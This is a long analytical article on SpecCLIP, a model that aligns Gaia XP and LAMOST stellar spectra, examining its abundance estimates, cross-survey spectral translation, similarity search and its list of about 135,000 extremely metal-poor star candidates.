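Zhao and colleagues write that the Gaia results surpass those of traditional low-resolution spectroscopy, but they name no pipeline or error for comparison. Older pipelines for spectra like LAMOST's often quote iron errors of 0.1 to 0.2 dex, so 0.08 dex may well be better than some of them. But those errors were measured on different stars and usually calculated differently. When discussing their LAMOST results, Zhao and colleagues warn that different test stars make comparisons with earlier work difficult.

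In the team's held-out tests, iron abundances estimated from Gaia's low-resolution spectra have about twice the scatter of those from LAMOST's sharper spectra, so the claim would be wrong if it meant that Gaia's spectra give better iron abundances. A fair test of the claim would compare SpecCLIP's Gaia estimates and LASP's LAMOST estimates with GALAH's values for the same stars, and calculate the scatter in the same way for both.

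### Measuring an element or guessing it from others

The SpecCLIP paper makes these outside comparisons only for velocity and iron, not for temperature, gravity, age or the other elements. For those elements, it is especially uncertain whether the model detects their effect on the spectrum or infers their abundances from correlated properties.

In the Milky Way, stars with less iron tend to have a higher ratio of alpha elements to iron. A network could therefore estimate [α/Fe] fairly well from iron alone, without using any magnesium or calcium lines. Similarly, it could estimate nitrogen partly from whether a star is a giant. As with oxygen, such estimates would be wrong for stars with an unusual history, which are often the ones astronomers are looking for.

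The doubt is greatest for Gaia. In the Sun's spectrum, the three magnesium lines near 517 nm together remove about as much light as a completely dark gap 0.4 nm wide. Absorption by lines this strong grows roughly with the square root of the abundance, so an extra 0.1 dex of magnesium, or 26 per cent more atoms, widens the gap by about 12 per cent, or 0.05 nm. Gaia's blue photometer spreads this extra absorption over 10 nm, so the brightness there falls by only about 0.5 per cent. Making the star 20 kelvin hotter changes the ratio of its light at 400 nm to that at 550 nm by a similar amount.

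Magnesium makes a local dip in the spectrum while temperature tilts the whole spectrum, so the two can be told apart in principle, but only with very precise spectra. Cool giants are more promising because molecules in their outer layers absorb light over much wider ranges of wavelength. The CH and CN bands depend on carbon and nitrogen, and the titanium oxide bands depend on two alpha elements, titanium and oxygen. Gaia spectra can therefore contain direct information about these elements in cool giants, but very little in hotter stars. SpecCLIP's R² of about 0.77 for [α/Fe] from Gaia spectra covers all the test stars together, so it does not show how accuracy differs between cool giants and hotter stars.

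Zhao and colleagues examined which spectral lines simple neural networks use to estimate a star's iron content. Using networks first trained on LAMOST spectra, they calculated how much the estimate for iron-poor stars changed when the brightness at each wavelength of their DESI spectra changed slightly, a method called saliency mapping. The estimate was most sensitive to the hydrogen line Hβ, then to the magnesium lines near 517 nm, and then to iron lines.

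In the seminar slides, Zhao notes that a human astronomer would use the same lines and writes, "The network isn't guessing." The map does show that the network responds to real spectral lines rather than to noise or instrument faults. But magnesium lines influence the iron estimate more than iron's own lines do, which supports the doubt about correlations. Some stars from small merged galaxies have 0.3 dex less magnesium than is usual for their iron content. If magnesium accounts for half of the network's estimate, the iron value for such a star will be about 0.15 dex too low.

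The map shows the size of each effect but not its direction, so it can't show whether a deeper magnesium line raises the iron estimate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on temperature, gravity and magnesium as well could make the maps respond mainly to true iron lines. They made the maps for networks that work directly on spectra and have not published any for SpecCLIP's embeddings.

In the SpecCLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues respond to the concern about accidental correlations by citing the model's accuracy on stars outside the training set. They take this as a sign that the model has learned physically meaningful features, but add that carefully designed tests are still needed. The accuracy rules out simple memorisation but not reliance on correlations, because the held-out stars come from the same population and follow the same patterns. Huang's slides describe the method's aim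 as summarising "empirical relationships/correlations" in large sets of spectra, which the method could do without measuring each element separately.

A first test could measure how much the spectrum adds to what correlations already provide. A researcher would train one network to estimate [α/Fe] only from temperature, gravity and iron, and compare it with the network that uses the embedding. If the first had an R² of 0.64 and the second 0.77, the share of the remaining variation that the embedding explains would be

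1 − (1 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.36

The 0.64 value is invented, since the SpecCLIP paper includes no such baseline. A result near zero would mean that the [α/Fe] estimates add almost no information beyond the other three properties. Even a high value would not be conclusive, because the embedding could contain information about a star's age, which also correlates with [α/Fe].

A more decisive test would change only one element. Researchers could use theory to compute two synthetic spectra that differ only in magnesium, then multiply a real spectrum by their ratio. This would add the effect of extra magnesium while keeping the star's other features and the instrument's faults. The magnesium estimate should then rise by the amount added, while the iron and calcium estimates stay the same. Real stars that break the usual patterns, such as iron-poor stars with unusually little magnesium, would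 provide a further check that does not depend on theory.

Zhao and colleagues suggest another tool, the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Ideally, each remaining number stands for one recognisable feature. This could show whether the model represents magnesium separately from iron. A researcher would still have to change the spectrum to find out which spectral lines affect a given number.

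### How a user can check the estimates

An astronomer who wants to use SpecCLIP's estimates can check most of this with a catalogue and a few plots:

1. Choose a catalogue that supplied none of the training labels, preferably one with sharper spectra. For iron, GALAH is suitable and APOGEE is not, because APOGEE supplied most of the labels.
2. Match the noise and brightness of the stars to those of the planned study. The iron comparisons used LAMOST spectra with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30, but Huang's slides list a catalogue of 7 million spectra that starts at 20.
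3. Divide the stars by iron content and temperature, with dwarfs and giants separate. In the team's later work on DESI spectra, one network had an R² of 0.922 overall but only 0.003 for the 79 test stars below −1.
4. Calculate the bias and the scatter in each group, both with and without clipping. With a scatter of 0.1 dex, 100 stars are enough to measure the bias to about 0.01 dex.
5. Plot the estimates against the reference values and look for plateaus or curves. Networks often pull extreme values towards the average, which a single figure for the whole sample can hide.
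6. For any element other than iron, compare stars with nearly the same temperature, gravity and iron but different amounts of that element. If the estimates do not follow the differences, the model is inferring the abundance from the other properties.

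## Translating spectra and searching for similar stars

SpecCLIP needs labelled stars to estimate temperature or iron content, but it can translate spectra and search for similar stars without them, because both tasks use the aligned embeddings directly. Zhao and colleagues measured translation errors on 50,000 pairs of spectra and gave two examples of searches.

### From one telescope's spectrum to the other's

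To translate a Gaia spectrum into a LAMOST spectrum, the model passes it through the Gaia encoder and projection network, and a decoder turns the resulting aligned embedding into a LAMOST spectrum. Translation from LAMOST to Gaia follows the same steps with the other set of networks. Only CLIP-p, CLIP-pr and CLIP-split have the decoders needed for translation.

To translate a Gaia spectrum into a LAMOST spectrum, the model has to infer narrow lines from the broad shape of the light, because the Gaia spectrum does not show them. In the other direction, it has to infer the star's colours, including the effect of dust, from its lines, because the prepared LAMOST spectrum has no continuum and ends at 560 nm.

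### How large the errors are

The 50,000 test pairs come from the tenth that the team held back from alignment. For each pair, the team translated one spectrum and compared the result with the other telescope's real spectrum of the same star. The error is an average of squared differences in which precisely measured points count more. Zhao and colleagues do not write out the formula, but their numbers fit

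E = Σ w (x − x̂)² / Σ w, with w = 1/σ²

Here *x* is a recorded value, x̂ is the translated one and σ is the measurement error. A point with an error of 0.01 counts four times as much as one with an error of 0.02. The formula must divide by Σ w because otherwise noise alone would bring the result close to 1, far above the Gaia figures.

For LAMOST, the team calculates σ by dividing each point's error by the fitted continuum. For Gaia, it combines the error at each wavelength with the error at 550 nm, the wavelength used to scale the spectrum. Zhao and colleagues say this weighting is not strictly exact. For example, the scaled brightness at 550 nm is 1 for every star and has no error, but the formula still gives a nonzero error there.

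| Version | Error, Gaia to LAMOST | Error, LAMOST to Gaia | Average similarity of true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | – | 0.783 |
| CLIP-r | – | – | 0.778 |
| CLIP-p | 0.3932 | 0.00320 | 0.782 |
| CLIP-pr | 0.3934 | 0.00315 | 0.778 |
| CLIP-split | 0.3929 | 0.00348 | 0.785 |

The three versions differ by about 0.1 per cent when translating Gaia spectra into LAMOST spectra, which is too little to matter. CLIP-split's error is about 10 per cent larger than CLIP-pr's when translating in the other direction.

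The two error columns cannot be compared directly because they probably use different units. The Gaia errors are measured relative to the star's brightness at 550 nm. The square root of 0.0032 is 0.057, so a typical error is about 6 per cent of that brightness. The LAMOST errors are probably in units of each spectrum's own standard deviation. The paper's formula for the prediction loss omits this rescaling, but according to its appendix, the LAMOST decoders work with rescaled spectra. The size of the error supports the appendix, because without rescaling a typical error would be 63 per cent of the continuum, far worse than predicting a flat spectrum with no absorption lines.

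Because the spectra are rescaled, predicting the mean value at every wavelength would give an error of about 1, so the translation accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the variation along a LAMOST spectrum. Some of the rest is noise, which no model could predict. If the values in a spectrum have a standard deviation of 0.06 and the noise is 0.02, noise contributes (0.02 / 0.06)² = 0.11 to the error. In an iron-poor star with weak lines and a standard deviation of 0.03, the same noise contributes 0.44.

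A flat line is also a very weak baseline. A more useful one would be the average LAMOST spectrum of stars with the same temperature and gravity, which would show how much the translation adds to a rough classification. Zhao and colleagues report no such baseline for translation in either direction.

The rescaling also prevents users from reading true line depths from a translated spectrum. Restoring them requires the mean and standard deviation of the original LAMOST spectrum, which the translation is meant to replace.

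### What a translated spectrum can show

In the seminar slides, Zhao describes the model as predicting a sharper spectrum "via shared physical information". Temperature, for instance, affects both the colours Gaia records and the hydrogen lines LAMOST records. The model can therefore identify a star of about 6,000 kelvin from its colours and supply the hydrogen lines that such stars usually have. If a detail leaves no trace in the Gaia spectrum, the model can only fill in what is typical of similar stars.

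"Typical" here means the median, because the team trained the decoders to minimise absolute errors, and the median is the single value with the smallest total absolute error. Suppose ten stars have identical Gaia spectra. In nine of them, a magnesium line removes 30 per cent of the light, leaving a brightness of 0.70. In the tenth, which has less magnesium, the line leaves 0.80. If the decoder predicts 0.70 for all ten, its errors add up to 0.10. If it predicts 0.71, they add up to 9 × 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.18. The total error is therefore smallest when the decoder predicts 0.70 for every star, including the unusual one. That star's translated spectrum would show a normal magnesium line, and an astronomer who measured magnesium from it would get a normal value.

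Velocity is an even clearer case, because it barely affects Gaia's XP spectra, so the decoder has to place the lines where they usually fall in similar stars. For a very fast star, the spectrum might look convincing, but every line would be in the wrong place.

Translation could hide the feature that makes an object interesting, such as the emission lines of a symbiotic star. In these systems, a red giant loses gas to a small, dense companion, usually a white dwarf, and the hot gas can produce bright emission lines. *The Galah survey and symbiotic stars. II* (2026) presents 44 new systems in which the companion gathers gas at the lowest detectable rates. If such a star had an Hβ emission line with as much light as 0.2 nm of the surrounding spectrum, the line would rise about 70 per cent above its surroundings in a LAMOST spectrum. Gaia would spread the line over about 10 nm, where it would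 add only about 2 per cent. A spectrum translated from Gaia's would probably look like that of an ordinary red giant, with no emission line.

Besides being blurred, Gaia's published XP spectra are sums of smooth mathematical curves, which have trouble reproducing sharp features, according to *The Galah survey and symbiotic stars. II*. Strong emission can survive, however, and *XP-TEAL* (2026) includes a catalogue of stars whose XP spectra show emission in the hydrogen line Hα. Even for these stars, SpecCLIP would have to infer the matching Hβ line, because Hα lies outside the LAMOST range it uses. It could learn to do so only if the training pairs included enough such stars.

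A translated spectrum is therefore a prediction and should not count as an independent measurement. An iron abundance measured from it adds no information about the star to what was already in the Gaia spectrum, so agreement between the two would not confirm the abundance. Translation is more useful for helping to choose which stars to observe for a real spectrum, and for finding stars whose real spectra differ from the prediction.

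### Using translation errors to find odd objects

Zhao and colleagues report that translation works well for most test stars but fails for some, particularly when translating from LAMOST to Gaia. They suspect the failures come from either unusual objects, such as unresolved binaries, or dust whose effect the model has learned poorly. A program could look for the unusual objects by translating millions of LAMOST spectra and listing the stars whose real Gaia spectra differ most from the predictions.

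Uncertainty about dust alone could account for much of the error. When the team estimated reddening from aligned LAMOST embeddings, the scatter was about 0.07 magnitudes. An error of that size changes the ratio of red to blue light by a factor of 10^(0.4 × 0.07) = 1.07, or about 7 per cent. The typical error of a translated Gaia spectrum is similar, at about 6 per cent, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

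The signal from an ordinary binary is no larger. If a Sun-like star has a companion of about 4,600 kelvin, the companion adds roughly 13 per cent to the light at 550 nm and 20 per cent at 800 nm. This raises the ratio of light at 800 nm to light at 550 nm by a factor of 1.20 / 1.13 = 1.06. The model may also predict part of this excess, because the companion's light is in the LAMOST spectrum too and can make the pair look like a slightly cooler single star.

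A binary of two identical stars would leave almost no signal, because its combined light has the same colours and lines as either star alone, apart from any difference in velocity. The binary is twice as bright as one such star at the same distance, but SpecCLIP discards overall brightness when it prepares the spectra. Binaries are also common among Sun-like stars, so the training pairs must include many of them, and the decoder may have learned to translate them as if they were normal.

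Calibration faults in the Gaia data are a third possible cause of large errors. *Vera C. Rubin LSST Synthetic Magnitudes derived from Gaia XP Spectra* (2026) lists them below 400 nm, between 500 and 600 nm, and above 950 nm. The middle range matters most for SpecCLIP because the team divides every Gaia spectrum by its brightness at 550 nm. If that value is 1 per cent too high, all the others become 1 per cent too low. The fault in this range depends on the star's brightness, so two stars with the same true spectrum could show different translation errors because one is fainter.

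Astronomers who use other methods to look for binaries in XP spectra correct for such effects first. *Constraining the Binary Fraction and Mass-Ratio Distribution of FGK Dwarfs* (2026), a study of roughly Sun-like stars, applies a published calibration correction to the spectra and removes the estimated effect of dust before calculating the stars' brightness in Gaia's colour bands.

A similar step could make SpecCLIP's translation errors more useful. Dust dims some wavelengths more than others, following a fairly well-known curve, so a researcher could multiply the predicted Gaia spectrum by that curve and adjust the amount of dust to see whether the mismatch disappears. If it does, dust is the likely cause. A mismatch that remains, such as the broad titanium oxide bands of a very cool companion, would be a better reason to look at the star again. This test would still miss some binaries,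 because a little extra dust can mimic the smooth red excess of a moderately cool companion.

The slides from April 2026 again list anomaly detection as a use of the model, but they do not include the systematic test that Zhao and colleagues had postponed. Gaia's fourth data release makes such a test much easier because it contains about 5.9 million orbital solutions for pairs of objects, according to ESA. A researcher could select the pairs that have LAMOST spectra and compare their translation errors with those of apparently single stars of the same temperature, brightness and reddening. If the two groups have similar errors, the method does not detect ordinary binaries, although it might still find stranger objects.

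### Searching by similarity

To search, an astronomer chooses one spectrum as the query. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and every embedding in a database, then sorts the results. The database can contain spectra from the same telescope or the other one. With CLIP-split, a search across telescopes uses only the shared numbers in each embedding.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with CLIP-pr on 82,057 spectra, a tenth of the number of pairs, and left the query out of the database. In the two examples they show, the retrieved spectra closely resemble the query. This is encouraging, but two examples are too few to show how often the search fails. Spectra that look alike on a plot can also differ in the weak lines that identify a rare star.

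An astronomer can also search indirectly, by finding LAMOST spectra similar to a star's LAMOST spectrum and then looking up the matching stars in Gaia's catalogue. This uses LAMOST's fine detail but finds only stars that LAMOST has observed. To reach the rest of Gaia's stars, the astronomer can either search across telescopes or compare the query star's own Gaia spectrum with other Gaia spectra. The second option is usually available because most LAMOST stars now have a Gaia spectrum. Zhao and colleagues do not report which works better. The LAMOST spectrum might give a less noisy query, while using the star's own Gaia spectrum avoids any errors in the alignment.

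The paper reports only one measure of alignment across the test pairs, their average similarity, which rises from 0.05 before alignment to about 0.78 afterward. The score before alignment would have been close to zero even if both embeddings had contained exactly the same information, so the low starting value does not mean that the two encoders had learned different things.

An average of 0.78 also does not show how often a search ranks the right star first, because that depends on the scores of all the wrong stars. If the closest wrong star scores 0.60, the true partner comes first. If 50 wrong stars score above 0.80, it comes fifty-first at best. When a fraction *p* of the *N* other stars scores higher than the true partner, its rank is

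rank = 1 + p × N

If *p* is one in a thousand, the true partner would rank about second among the 1,024 stars of a training batch, about 83rd in a database of 82,057, and behind about 1.8 million others among 1.8 billion Gaia spectra. A model can therefore do well in training and still be unable to pick out one star from all of Gaia.

In the paper's results, average similarity appears to be a poor guide to ranking. CLIP-pr reached a lower contrastive loss than CLIP-split during training, so it was better at giving true partners a high probability within a batch, but its average similarity was lower (0.778 compared with 0.785). Zhao and colleagues point out that the loss depends on relative scores, and that similarities tend to be lower with 768 numbers than with 512.

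Search is usually measured by its retrieval rate, the share of queries for which the matching spectrum ranks first or in the top ten. The SpecCLIP preprint gives no retrieval rate. Zhao and colleagues have released the trained models needed for search and translation, so anyone with matched spectra can calculate the rate.

The aim of the search is to find other stars of the same kind. Even a good rate of retrieving the same star from both surveys would not fully show that SpecCLIP can do this, and astronomers can already match a star across surveys by its position in the sky. A direct test would use some members of a known class, such as stars with unusually strong carbon bands, as queries and count how many of the other members appear among the first hundred results.

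A search for a rare type of star can return far more false candidates than real ones. If one star in a million is of that type, 1.8 billion spectra contain about 1,800 examples. If the search also gives high scores to one ordinary star in a thousand, it returns 1.8 million false candidates, or about a thousand for every real one. The search would still shorten the list a thousandfold, but astronomers would need another way to narrow it before using telescope time.

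### How many Gaia spectra there are to search

Zhao and colleagues propose searching the Gaia XP database for rare types of star. Gaia's third data release contains averaged XP spectra for 219,224,825 sources, according to ESA's *5.3.6 Catalogue of BP/RP spectra in Gaia DR3*, or about a ninth of the two billion stars they mention. Nearly all are brighter than magnitude 17.65, and each had to have more than 15 detector measurements. ESA made exceptions for some groups of special interest, including about 100,000 candidate white dwarfs and 19,000 very cool dwarfs.

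The figure of two billion may come from Gaia's main catalogue. Panyos (2026) writes in *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* that the fourth release covers the positions, motions and brightnesses of nearly two billion stars. A star can have all of these without a published spectrum. But the fourth release has 8.3 times as many averaged XP spectra as the third, so the figure is now only slightly too high.

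The averaged XP spectra in the fourth release draw on 66 months of observations, up from 34 in the third. If random noise falls with the square root of the observing time, it should be about 28 per cent lower for stars that were already in the third release. The fourth release is also the first to include XP spectra from individual passes of the satellite. ESA lists about 121 billion of them, or about 66 for every averaged spectrum. They could show whether an odd-looking star has changed over time, which an average hides.

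Searching all 1.82 billion embeddings is feasible. With 768 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, compared with 22 terabytes for the averaged spectra. One query requires about 1.4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds once the data are in memory.

The quality of the results is less certain. Most of the 1.6 billion additional spectra must belong to stars fainter than the old limit of magnitude 17.65. A star of magnitude 20 appears about nine times fainter than one at that limit, so its spectrum is much noisier. SpecCLIP's Gaia encoder was trained mainly on stars that LAMOST had also observed, which are far brighter than most of the new ones.

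All the data in the fourth release are also newly processed, so even a star used in training may have a slightly different spectrum. Before relying on a large search, a user could compare the embeddings of the same stars in both releases. ESA warns that a source's identification number can change between releases, so the user should match the stars with the official table that links the two sets of numbers.

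## Using SpecCLIP to find ancient stars and study planet hosts

Zhao and colleagues on the SpecCLIP team used the model to estimate iron abundances from Gaia's XP spectra and found 135,370 candidates with [Fe/H] between −5 and −3. Astronomers call stars below −3 extremely metal-poor and stars below −2 very metal-poor.

### What stars with almost no iron can show

An extremely metal-poor star may contain heavy elements from only one or a few earlier explosions, so its composition can show what kind of star exploded. Thai, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating classifications of extremely metal-poor candidates selected from Gaia XP spectra*, measured the compositions of two stars. One has [Fe/H] = −2.93, just above the extremely metal-poor limit of −3. Relative to iron, it has about 12 times as much carbon and 8 times as much magnesium as the Sun. This pattern fits a massive star that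 exploded weakly, throwing out its lighter elements while much of its iron fell back. The other star, at about −3.2, has unusually little magnesium and very little strontium or barium. It probably formed in a tiny galaxy that later merged with the Milky Way.

The number of such stars is informative too. In Chen, Orkney and colleagues (2025), in *The dawn is quiet II*, the number of stars *n* at each iron abundance between −3 and −2 follows

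log₁₀ n = k × [Fe/H] + constant

With k = 1, stars are ten times rarer at −3 than at −2. In the team's models of the young Milky Way, a k near 0.6 requires at least a billion solar masses of cold gas at the start. A k of 1 or more fits a smaller initial supply that grew as gas flowed in.

Chen and colleagues measured k in ten catalogues based on Gaia XP spectra and got values from 0.63 to 3.44, which means that the number of stars falls between −2 and −3 by a factor of 4 in one catalogue and about 2,750 in another. They attribute the differences mainly to the training labels and to how each catalogue selects its stars. The steepest drop comes from a catalogue whose labels include few stars below −2. If false candidates make up a larger share of the stars near −3 than near −2, they flatten the curve and make the young Milky Way seem richer in gas than it was.

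### Why these stars are hard to find

Extremely metal-poor stars are rare, and their spectra have few strong lines. Earlier searches used the calcium lines near 395 nm, which led astronomers to a star with a metallicity of −4.5 as early as 1984, as Chen and colleagues recount. These lines lie outside the LAMOST range that SpecCLIP uses. Gaia's XP spectra include them, but blur them with nearby parts of the spectrum.

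Hot stars behind dust are the main source of confusion. Dust can give a hot star the colours of a much cooler one, and hot stars have few metal lines. In a blurred spectrum, such a star looks like an extremely metal-poor giant, which is cool and has almost no metal lines.

### SpecCLIP's candidates and the metal-poor heart

The candidates come from the Gaia half of CLIP-pr, one of SpecCLIP's five versions. Zhao and colleagues mapped them across the sky and found a strong concentration toward the centre of the Milky Way. They compare it to the "metal-poor heart" described in 2022, but say the candidates have much lower iron abundances.

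In *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way* (2022), Rix, Chandra and colleagues estimated the overall metal content of about 2 million bright giants within 30 degrees of the Galactic centre, using each star's XP spectrum and infrared brightness. This measure, [M/H], is similar to [Fe/H]. About 18,000 of the stars had an [M/H] between −2.7 and −1.5. They are concentrated around the centre, and their distribution fits a bell curve with a width of 2.7 kiloparsecs, or about 9,000 light-years. The whole population, including its fainter stars, has a mass of at least 50 million Suns.

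Rix and colleagues conclude that these stars most likely formed before the oldest part of the Milky Way's disc, more than about 12.5 billion years ago. At that time, several large pieces were merging to form the early galaxy. Most of the stars still orbit near the centre, and those with metallicities below −2 show almost no shared rotation. Some others pass through on long, narrow orbits and probably came from Gaia-Sausage-Enceladus, a galaxy that merged with the Milky Way.

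SpecCLIP's list starts at −3, below the range of the 2022 sample. If enough of its 135,370 candidates are real, they would show that the central concentration continues among stars with even less iron. This is plausible because the earliest stars should be common where the first large pieces merged.

### How errors can outnumber real stars

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 star in 100,000 is extremely metal-poor and that a model wrongly gives 1 ordinary star in 1,000 an [Fe/H] below −3. Among 100 million stars, there would be 1,000 extremely metal-poor stars and about 100,000 false candidates. Even if the model found all 1,000, only about 1 candidate in 100 would be extremely metal-poor. For half the candidates to be correct, the model could wrongly give such a value to only 1 ordinary star in 100,000.

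Quality cuts remove stars whose estimates are likely to be wrong, such as those with noisy spectra or a lot of dust in front of them. They usually remove some genuine targets as well. The next table continues the example with invented cuts.

| Cuts | Real stars left | False candidates left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Remove 99% of false candidates and 30% of real stars | 700 | 1,000 | 41% |
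| Remove 99.9% of false candidates and 50% of real stars | 500 | 100 | 83% |

A small error rate could account for SpecCLIP's whole list of candidates. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many spectra they searched or what quality cuts they used. If they searched all 219 million averaged XP spectra in Gaia's third data release, misjudging 1 star in 1,600 would produce about 137,000 false candidates.

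It is uncertain how many extremely metal-poor stars to expect among the 219 million. Rix and colleagues found more than 4,000 stars with metallicities below −2 among their 2 million giants. If the number falls tenfold for each further dex, about 400 of the giants, or 1 in 5,000, are below −3. At that rate, the 219 million stars would include about 44,000 extremely metal-poor ones, a third of the number on SpecCLIP's list. At the example's rate of 1 in 100,000, they would include only about 2,200. Neither rate was measured on the stars SpecCLIP searched, but both suggest that a list this long needs careful checking.

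Ordinary measurement errors are probably not the main problem. They do lengthen the list, because more stars lie just above −3 than just below it, so more move down across the limit than up. If the number of stars changes tenfold per dex and the errors follow a bell curve of width σ, the list grows by a factor of

exp[(2.303 × σ)² / 2]

The factor is 1.09, or 9 per cent more candidates, for an error of 0.18 dex, the upper limit the team reports for stars below −2. It is 1.41 for 0.36 dex, the uncertainty in *Metallicities for more than 10 million stars derived from Gaia BP/RP spectra* (2024). The greater danger is a small number of very large errors, such as a hot star with normal iron that the model places at −3.5. The 0.18 dex figure is a poor measure of these because the team discarded the largest errors before calculating it.

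### Estimates beyond the training labels

SpecCLIP's iron labels reach only about −4, so any estimate between −5 and −4 is an extrapolation. Its small networks can return any number, even when the training set has no similar star to support it. The decision trees that Rix and colleagues used cannot go far beyond their training range, because they sort stars into groups and give each group an average of its labels.

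Real stars with extremely little iron tend to cause the opposite error. *The Extremely Metal Rich Knot of Stars* (2024) reports that models trained on XP spectra recognise exceptionally metal-poor stars but give them metallicities too close to those of ordinary stars. If SpecCLIP does the same, a real star at −4.5 might appear at −3.8, and an estimate of −4.5 could indicate a faulty spectrum or a type of star missing from the training labels. Zhao and colleagues do not give the number of candidates below −4, but a user could easily set them aside.

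### Whether dust could create the concentration

The Galactic centre lies in the plane of the Milky Way's disc, where dust is thickest and young, hot stars are common. False candidates should therefore be concentrated along the same plane as the real ones near the centre.

SpecCLIP may be especially vulnerable there, because the Gaia encoder's training set probably contains few stars from near the centre. The collections that supplied the iron labels below −2 probably include few stars behind thick dust, so the model has probably been trained on few stars that are both very metal-poor and strongly reddened.

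Dust also hides stars, which counteracts a false concentration. In the 2022 map, stars with little metal are almost absent from the dustiest strip along the plane, because those behind the dust are too faint to enter the sample. An uneven map near the centre may therefore reflect the dust more than the distribution of the stars.

Rix and colleagues had several reasons to trust their concentration:

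- They removed about 2 per cent of their sample as reddened hot stars, using a combination of colours that responds to metal lines. That is roughly 40,000 stars, more than twice as many as the 18,000 in the metal-poor group, although not all of them would have entered it.
- Their estimates agreed with APOGEE's even for stars that dust dims by about 3 magnitudes, or a factor of 16, in visible light. The test stars were part of the training set, but comparisons with other surveys also showed little bias.
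- The stars with the least metal had parallaxes close to the value expected at the Galactic centre. (A parallax is the small yearly shift in a star's position that reveals its distance.) Hot stars in the nearby disc would have had larger ones.

The same checks would work for SpecCLIP's list, although parallaxes are less precise for faint stars. The map provides another check. A bell curve with a width of 2.7 kiloparsecs covers about 18 degrees of sky at the distance of the Galactic centre, so a real concentration should extend well above and below the Galactic plane, while reddened hot stars should stay much closer to it.

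The stars' motions provide a further test. Disc stars orbit the Galaxy's centre at about 220 kilometres per second, while very metal-poor stars, as a group, show little rotation around it. Chen and colleagues found many stars with disc-like speeds in several XP catalogues, especially at metallicities between −1.8 and −1.5, and suspect that many are ordinary disc stars whose metal content was underestimated. In two catalogues, similar contamination reappeared below about −2.6. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the stars in their samples had the velocity measurements this test needs, but the same share of SpecCLIP's list would be roughly 7,000 to 14,000 stars.

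### What spectroscopy found for other lists

Nobody appears to have published spectroscopic follow-up of SpecCLIP's own candidates by December 2026. Zhao and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that a dedicated study of the sample was under way, aimed at understanding the early Milky Way. That study might not involve new spectra. The closest evidence comes from candidates that other methods selected from XP spectra.

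Thai and colleagues chose 90 bright stars with estimated metal content below −2.5 from the vetted list of giants in a 2023 catalogue by Andrae, Chandra and Rix. They observed the stars in early 2024 with a 2.2-metre telescope in Chile, at a resolving power of 48,000, about a thousand times that of Gaia's XP spectra. Fifteen of the 90 were hot stars behind dust. The other 75 were all very metal-poor, and 13 of them were at or below −3. Most were already known, but 20 very metal-poor and 2 extremely metal-poor stars were new.

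All 69 candidates more than 10 degrees from the plane were metal-poor, compared with only 6 of the 21 closer to it. For the stars confirmed as metal-poor, the catalogue's estimates agreed well with the new measurements down to a metallicity of about −3, and were more often too high than too low.

These results show that XP spectra can identify metal-poor stars reliably where there is little dust, but they do not give a success rate for SpecCLIP. The 83 per cent overall rate counts every star with a metallicity below −2, whereas the stars on SpecCLIP's list have estimated metallicities below −3. The stars in these results were also brighter than magnitude 13, while most XP spectra in Gaia's third release extend to magnitude 17.65, about 70 times fainter. Quality cuts had also already removed many doubtful stars from the vetted list.

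One of those cuts requires a parallax at least five times larger than its error, which removes distant giants. It excluded a recently discovered star below −4 because its measured parallax was negative, which can happen when the error is larger than the true value. Thai and colleagues recommend dropping this cut and loosening those on temperature and infrared brightness.

Ye, Aguado and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Milky Way with Gaia BP/RP Spectra. III*, tested their own list of stars, chosen by estimated metal content and by how well a model fitted the spectrum. They observed 15 candidates and found five extremely metal-poor stars, four of them new. For candidates with an estimated metal content at or below −3, they give a yield of five out of eight, or 63 per cent. With so few stars, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 39 to 82 per cent. They quote 38 per cent for another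 XP catalogue, which estimates metal content from the brightness around the calcium lines.

Correcting for dust seems to help. Thai and colleagues also checked a 2024 catalogue by Yao and colleagues, which lists nearly 200,000 candidates. Its method corrects the XP spectra for reddening and gives the probability that a star is very metal-poor, instead of a value for its metal content. None of the 15 hot stars is on its lists, and most of the 75 real metal-poor stars have a high probability. But an astronomer can't use the probability that a star is below −2 to determine whether it is at −2.2 or −3.5.

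Thai and colleagues also checked another catalogue, whose training set included hotter stars. It identified all 15 contaminants but overestimated the metal content of real metal-poor stars by up to 2 dex. SpecCLIP's temperature labels reach 13,500 kelvin, so the model can identify at least some hot stars. Comparing its temperature and iron estimates might remove many false candidates, though dust that distorts one network's estimate for a star could distort the other's too.

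XP searches can also miss the stars that astronomers most want. Thai and colleagues found strong carbon enhancement in only 4 of the 64 stars with carbon measurements (6 per cent), compared with the 20 to 40 per cent that is normal for very metal-poor stars. They suspect that XP methods favour stars poor in all heavy elements over those poor in iron alone. Dust can also hide real metal-poor stars. They mention 12 extremely metal-poor stars that another team found by chance near the Galactic plane. Two XP catalogues had labelled all 12 as richer in metals.

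The best first targets for a telescope would be bright SpecCLIP candidates far from the plane, with iron estimates between −4 and −3. These should give the highest yield, but testing whether the central concentration is real requires a random sample of candidates near the centre, including faint and dusty ones. Some candidates elsewhere in the sky may already have LAMOST spectra, so SpecCLIP could re-estimate their iron from this much sharper data before anyone uses telescope time.

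### The claim about planet-hosting stars

The Chinese Academy of Sciences report says SpecCLIP "has already been applied in multiple cutting-edge exploration missions". According to the report, one mission searches for Earth-like planets, and the model "accurately characterized" stars with planets and made screening for potentially habitable planets more efficient. The report names no mission, project or paper and does not give the number of stars. The SpecCLIP paper includes no test on planet-hosting stars, and Zhao's slides from April 2026 do not mention them.

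The use itself is sensible, because most measurements of a planet depend on its star. When a planet crosses in front of a star, it blocks a share of the light equal to

(planet's radius / star's radius)²

If the star is 10 per cent larger than astronomers assumed, so is the planet. The star's size and temperature also determine how much light it gives off, and therefore the distance at which a planet can have a mild climate.

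In SpecCLIP's published results, temperature estimates made with LAMOST spectra and the simple networks have a scatter of about 130 kelvin. For a star like the Sun, an error of that size changes the calculated light output by about 9 per cent and the distance of the habitable zone by about 4.5 per cent. Surface gravity estimates have a scatter of about 0.08 dex, so if the star's mass is known, its radius can be calculated to about 10 per cent.

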